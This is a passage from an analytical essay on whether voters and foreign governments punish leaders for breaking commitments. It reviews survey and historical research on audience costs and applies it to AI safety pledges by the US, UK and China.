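Now suppose a successor who never made the promise takes over. Some voters may still dislike seeing the country go back on its word, but they have less reason to blame the new leader. If a is 4 and q is 0.3, the expected loss is 1.2, and the successor will drop a rule that the predecessor, with q at 0.4, would have kept. This can happen even if the two leaders hold the same beliefs about AI and rely on the same supporters. Audience costs may therefore make individual leaders matter for reasons unrelated to personality, and a study of leaders' characters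 or backgrounds would miss this effect.

A successor who campaigned against the promise may be punished for keeping it. If this successor would lose 5 with a probability of 0.6 by keeping it, the expected loss is 3, and dropping the promise is the better choice as long as g is above −1.8. Trump was in roughly this position in January 2025. He had publicly promised to cancel Biden's AI order, so keeping it could have embarrassed him.

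### What voters punish in surveys

Audience costs are hard to observe, because leaders who expect to be punished heavily for an empty threat will avoid making one. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, addressed this problem with survey experiments. More than 1,000 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The president's standing was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after staying out as promised. The penalty was greater if the president had escalated further before backing down.

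In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested whether voters would also punish a president who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. They recruited 2,226 people online in 2014 and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 370.

| What the president said and did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% |
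| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for dropping the threat (51 against 29) and 12 for breaking the promise to stay out (53 against 41). The second figure is probably the better guide to AI, since a promise to hold back a technology is also a promise not to do something. Its 95% confidence interval is fairly wide, from 4 to 19 points. The sample was also unusually young, and Levy and colleagues think some respondents may have read the promise as a promise to stay out only for now.

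In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, a president who cited new information when dropping a threat was more popular than one who had never made it. The idea for this test came from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz. In their 2012 experiment, 33% approved of a president who never got involved and 39% approved of one who made a threat and withdrew it after learning something new, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In both studies, the president had new intelligence and military experts agreed with the decision. When Levy and colleagues tested these two justifications separately in a follow-up survey, each reduced the penalty for backing down, the intelligence slightly more.

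New information about AI appears constantly, so a leader who wants to drop a pledge can usually find an excuse. But experts may refuse to endorse that excuse. If a prime minister received a letter like the one the AI Security Institute sent Burnham, then cited new information to justify dropping a safety pledge, that information would support keeping the pledge.

Scholars disagree about what respondents are punishing. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that some people object to the president's inconsistency and others to the threat itself, and they call the penalty for the threat a *belligerence cost*. Comparing a president who makes an empty threat with one who stays out measures both penalties together. Separating them also requires asking people about a president who makes the threat and carries it out. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, that president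 had 53% approval, against 51% for one who stayed out, so the average belligerence cost was about zero. But an average can hide hawks who liked the threat and doves who hated it. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the size and source of the penalty depend on which voters a leader relies on.

A third possibility is that backing down makes a president look incompetent. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) attributes most of the measured penalty to this. Levy and colleagues, however, found that competence had only limited and uneven effects, and that respondents worried more about whether other countries would believe American promises in future. If voters care about competence, a leader can abandon a foolish AI pledge without losing support, and perhaps even gain some. But if they care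 about whether the country keeps its word, the leader will still lose some support.

*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested public reactions to empty threats during the presidential transition of 2016, and found that Republicans punished Trump as much as Democrats did. Both Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty by explaining that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. The respondents had not yet seen Trump govern, however, and after two terms they may have firmer opinions of him.

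All of these experiments estimate *a* with *q* held close to 1, because every respondent reads both what the president said and what he then did. Outside a survey, most voters would miss one or the other. The experiments also don't show whether disapproval would change anyone's vote two years later. Trager and Vavreck (2011) add in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A leader has to choose between the two, so a 16-point penalty for backing down will not make a threat credible if the penalty for war would be 30 points.

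*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) is closer to the subject of AI agreements. It separated people's reactions to a broken international trade agreement from their reactions to the trade policy itself. In the version Chaudoin published in 2014, people without firm views on trade minded the breach most, while protectionists and free traders mostly judged the policy. If AI is similar, leaders may face the most opposition to breaking a safety pledge while most voters have no settled opinion about AI, but that is also when voters are least likely to hear about the breach.

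### What leaders have paid in real crises

Historical research gives the theory much less support. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They argue that leaders usually avoid the kind of threat the theory requires. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no case where a threat created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and those who issued clear ultimatums had nearly always already decided to fight.

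A leader who has made a vague threat can avoid acting on it by claiming that it did not cover what the opponent did, that concessions on another matter have made action unnecessary, or that some minor gesture has already fulfilled it. One of Snyder and Borghard's examples of the last claim is "we boycotted their Olympics".

They also found that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Obama's "red line" against the use of chemical weapons in Syria is a later example. When Syria crossed it in 2013, most Americans opposed air strikes, and Obama accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons instead. Politicians and foreign policy experts complained about American credibility for years afterwards, but few voters had wanted him to keep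 his word. Where the public does want a hard line, it will resent a retreat whether or not there was a threat, so it is very hard to isolate how much it punishes a leader for inconsistency.

Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He examined about a dozen great-power crises that involved a democracy and were settled without war, and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them. The theory requires the opponent to understand that the democratic leader cannot easily retreat, and he saw few signs that opponents reasoned this way.

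Slantchev, replying to Trachtenberg in 2012, objects that the theory does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. Evidence that democratic leaders rarely commit themselves therefore counts against a further assumption, which Fearon did make, rather than against the theory itself. Defenders of the theory also argue that leaders who avoid commitments so carefully must fear the consequences of breaking them. That seems right, but this defense also limits the theory, because leaders who fear audience costs too much to risk them can't use them to persuade anybody.

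Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about the theory but consider case studies a poor way to test it. A president who fears the voters may not say so in a meeting where someone is taking notes, and an opponent who backs down because the president fears them may record a more honorable reason.

A more favourable statistical study, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), by Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco, estimates a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries, using the values that best fit the record of which countries started disputes, stood firm or backed down. A country with higher costs starts more disputes, because both it and its opponent expect it to stand firm. Yet higher costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful, since each country would hesitate to provoke the others. These estimates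 depend on the model's assumptions. If governments stand firm for some other reason, such as a hawkish public, the method will count that as an audience cost.

This research suggests that voters will punish a leader for clearly breaking a commitment if somebody shows them the breach, but that leaders mostly avoid clear breaches. The wording of an AI pledge therefore probably matters more than the anger voters would feel in principle if it were broken.

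### Leaders who don't face voters

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats can generate audience costs too. A party committee or a group of generals can punish a leader if its members have reason to act together, and foreigners will take that risk into account if they can see it. She analysed international disputes and found democracies no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies. The main exceptions were regimes in which one man controlled the army and police, so nobody could safely organise against him.

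Ordinary citizens may also have some influence. In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe published two survey experiments from China on territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing, or *bluster*, so the government gained from tough talk as long as it didn't say what it would do.

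Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because citizens otherwise have no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates also suggest that the press matters, as do the rules for appointing and removing leaders and a country's historical rivalries.

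Xi would face little audience cost for breaking his promise that AI will always remain under human control. China's press is not free, his colleagues have little power to remove him, and the promise is vague. American officials may still have good reason to believe him, since no ruler wants to lose control of his own weapons, but the fact that he made the promise in public adds little.

### Who can sell an agreement

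An audience can punish leaders for making an agreement as well as for failing to follow through. A leader's reputation matters in the first case. Voters seldom know enough to judge an arms treaty or a protocol on AI, so they look at who signed it.

Suppose half of all possible agreements with a rival are good for the country. A dove would sign every good one and 80% of the bad ones, while a hawk would sign 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Voters should then put the chance that an agreement is good at 56% (1/1.8) if a dove signed it and 86% (0.6/0.7) if a hawk signed it, even if the text is the same.

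*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) found in survey experiments that hawks have an advantage when they seek better relations with an enemy. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage held whether or not the attempt succeeded. A dove can partly make up for it by giving sceptics something they want, as Obama did with his spending on nuclear weapons, but that makes the agreement more expensive.

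Trump therefore started with an advantage over Harris in talks with Xi. He had restricted China's access to chips and said repeatedly that America must win, so few Republicans could suspect him of being soft on China when he discussed an incident channel. An agreement that would have been politically risky for a Democratic president was fairly safe for him. Any estimate of how much more willing Harris would have been to cooperate with China should allow for this, since she might have had more trouble winning support at home for the cooperation she wanted.

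Hawks may be at a disadvantage abroad. In other experiments, American respondents judged a foreign hawk less sincere than a foreign dove who made the same gesture, and they were generally more willing to support a friendly response to the dove. If Chinese officials think the same way, the hawk who can most easily get an agreement through at home will have the hardest time convincing them that he means it.

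### Does a new leader start afresh?

A broken promise may also damage relations with other governments, which might hold it against either the leader or the country. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued that states can gain by punishing the leader, refusing to cooperate with one who cheats and resuming when someone else takes over. This gives voters a practical reason to remove a leader who cheats, even if they don't care about honesty. If foreign cooperation is worth 5 to them and they prefer their leader to the challenger by only 3, they should choose the challenger. The threat works best where leaders are easy to replace, so on this theory democratic leaders should be more trustworthy partners.

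It works less well against the United States on AI. Other governments would need to withhold something American voters value, and most of them depend on American models and chips. Britain could hardly punish a president by refusing to share safety research without hurting itself more.

Jonathan Renshon, Dafoe and Paul Huth asked in 2018 whether people judge a state by the country's past behaviour or by its leader's. In two survey experiments, one abstract and the other about a conflict between the United States and Iran, they found that countries' reputations had large effects and leaders' reputations moderate ones. A leader's reputation mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision.

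This affects p, the probability that the other side will show restraint. In the assurance game, a government shows restraint only if p is above 2/3. If a country has kept 80% of its promises and its new leader has personally kept 40%, a government that gives the country's record three quarters of the weight will put p at 0.7 and show restraint. One that weights the two records equally will put p at 0.6 and race. A change of leader in one country could thus start a race even though nobody in the other has changed their mind.

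The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Each time, foreign governments could blame or credit the new president. But a country that keeps electing presidents who reverse each other earns a reputation of its own. Partners should discount any American promise that has to outlast the president who makes it, and the repeal of Biden's AI order gives them no reason to trust such promises more.

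### How binding were the AI pledges?

Voters can punish a broken AI pledge only if they learn of the breach and recognise it as one. Most pledges made since 2023 would fail one of these conditions.

| Commitment | What would count as breaking it? | Who could find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Unclear, because it states concerns and an intention to cooperate | Nobody with certainty |
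| Biden's order 14110, 2023 | Repealing it or not enforcing it | Everyone in the case of repeal |
| Labour's manifesto, 2024 | Passing no binding rules, though it set no date | Everyone, eventually |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Letting AI decide on their use | Very few people, since command systems are secret |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, 2026 | Unclear, because Bessent described it in two ways | Very few people |
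| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | No agreement by the summit | Everyone |

The two clearest domestic commitments were Biden's order, which Trump repealed, and Labour's promise of a bill, which the government failed to carry out. Both outcomes fit the theory poorly, but neither case is a fair test. Trump had never made Biden's commitment. Labour's promise had no deadline, so Starmer could say each year that a bill was still coming, and by the time he resigned he had larger political problems than the lack of one.

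Burnham's proposal has a date and a place, so failure would be obvious. But the deadline applies only to signing an agreement, not to its content. As November 2027 approaches, he will face pressure from the audience cost to come home with some text, and the G20's members could supply one by removing whatever Washington and Beijing dislike. Weak wording attracted wide support in a similar way in New Delhi. His fear of embarrassment makes a compact more likely and may well make it weaker. It also helps his opponents in the negotiations, who know how badly he needs their signatures.

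Someone must also be able to tell the public when a government or company has broken its word on testing. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the American testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both are government bodies, so even the better-funded one may not be free to publish findings that embarrass ministers.

Public opinion favours AI safety rules in general. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. But people can support a policy without letting it decide their vote, so these majorities don't necessarily imply a large audience cost. If 80% of voters support a pledge, 3% of those would switch parties over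 it, and q is 0.2, a leader who breaks it should expect to lose about half a percent of the vote. An industry that dislikes the pledge may easily offer donations and investment that are worth more to the leader than those votes.

Legislators have been quicker to act than voters. The American Senate voted almost unanimously against a ban on state AI laws, which was a clear rebuke to the administration. But that vote was about removing domestic rules, and nothing comparable happened when the United States refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris. Few people defend a summit declaration the way governors, attorneys general and local campaigners defend state laws.

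Experiments on autonomous weapons suggest that public support for restraint also depends on what rivals do. Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons if they thought other countries or armed groups were doing so. If the same is true of advanced AI, a US leader who breaks a pledge can escape much of the blame by pointing to China. Breaking a pledge would then do the least political damage when the two countries most distrust each other, which is also when a binding promise would be most useful.

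An experiment on AI pledges would need many more respondents than one on military threats. With groups of 370, a survey can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Breaking an AI pledge might lower a president's support by only 4 points, since fewer people have strong feelings about it than about a war. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a researcher would need about 2,450 people in each group. If a smaller survey found no penalty, that would be weak evidence that none exists. It would also help to vary how precise the pledge was, whether this president or a predecessor made it, and whether China had kept its side, because the theory's predictions depend on these conditions.

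### Trump's two guardrails

In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the morning of the 24th, before his White House summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg reports that Bessent had meanwhile proposed the incident channel that the summit produced. By November Trump himself was talking about joint guardrails.

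If the posts were a public commitment, Trump broke it within two months. He may have been bargaining. In Putnam's theory, negotiators gain from tight constraints at home, and Bessent could have told the Chinese that the president would never accept anything more ambitious than a notification channel. Or Trump may have been reassuring investors and supporters who disliked regulation. The posts would then have given him cover for a modest concession, much as bluster did for the government in Weiss and Dafoe's experiments. It is also possible that he and his officials did not coordinate. In his post of the 24th, he said that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, and hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always be under human control. That fits poor coordination better than a careful strategy, but there is no good evidence about what Trump intended.

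Whatever he intended, the posts did little to constrain him. He could agree to a channel for reporting accidents and still claim that he had left AI exactly where it was, because such a channel places no limit on American companies. "Moderate regulations" are harder to reconcile with a guardrail consisting of prosecutors or the president's own intelligence. Still, he could call them a response to new dangers or say they served America's interest, and the experiments suggest that voters of both parties would accept either excuse.

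Chinese officials should therefore have learned little from Trump's rejection of guardrails in September or his support for them in November, since he could drop either position easily. If he wanted Beijing to believe him, he could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, or give the American testing body a budget closer to its British counterpart's.
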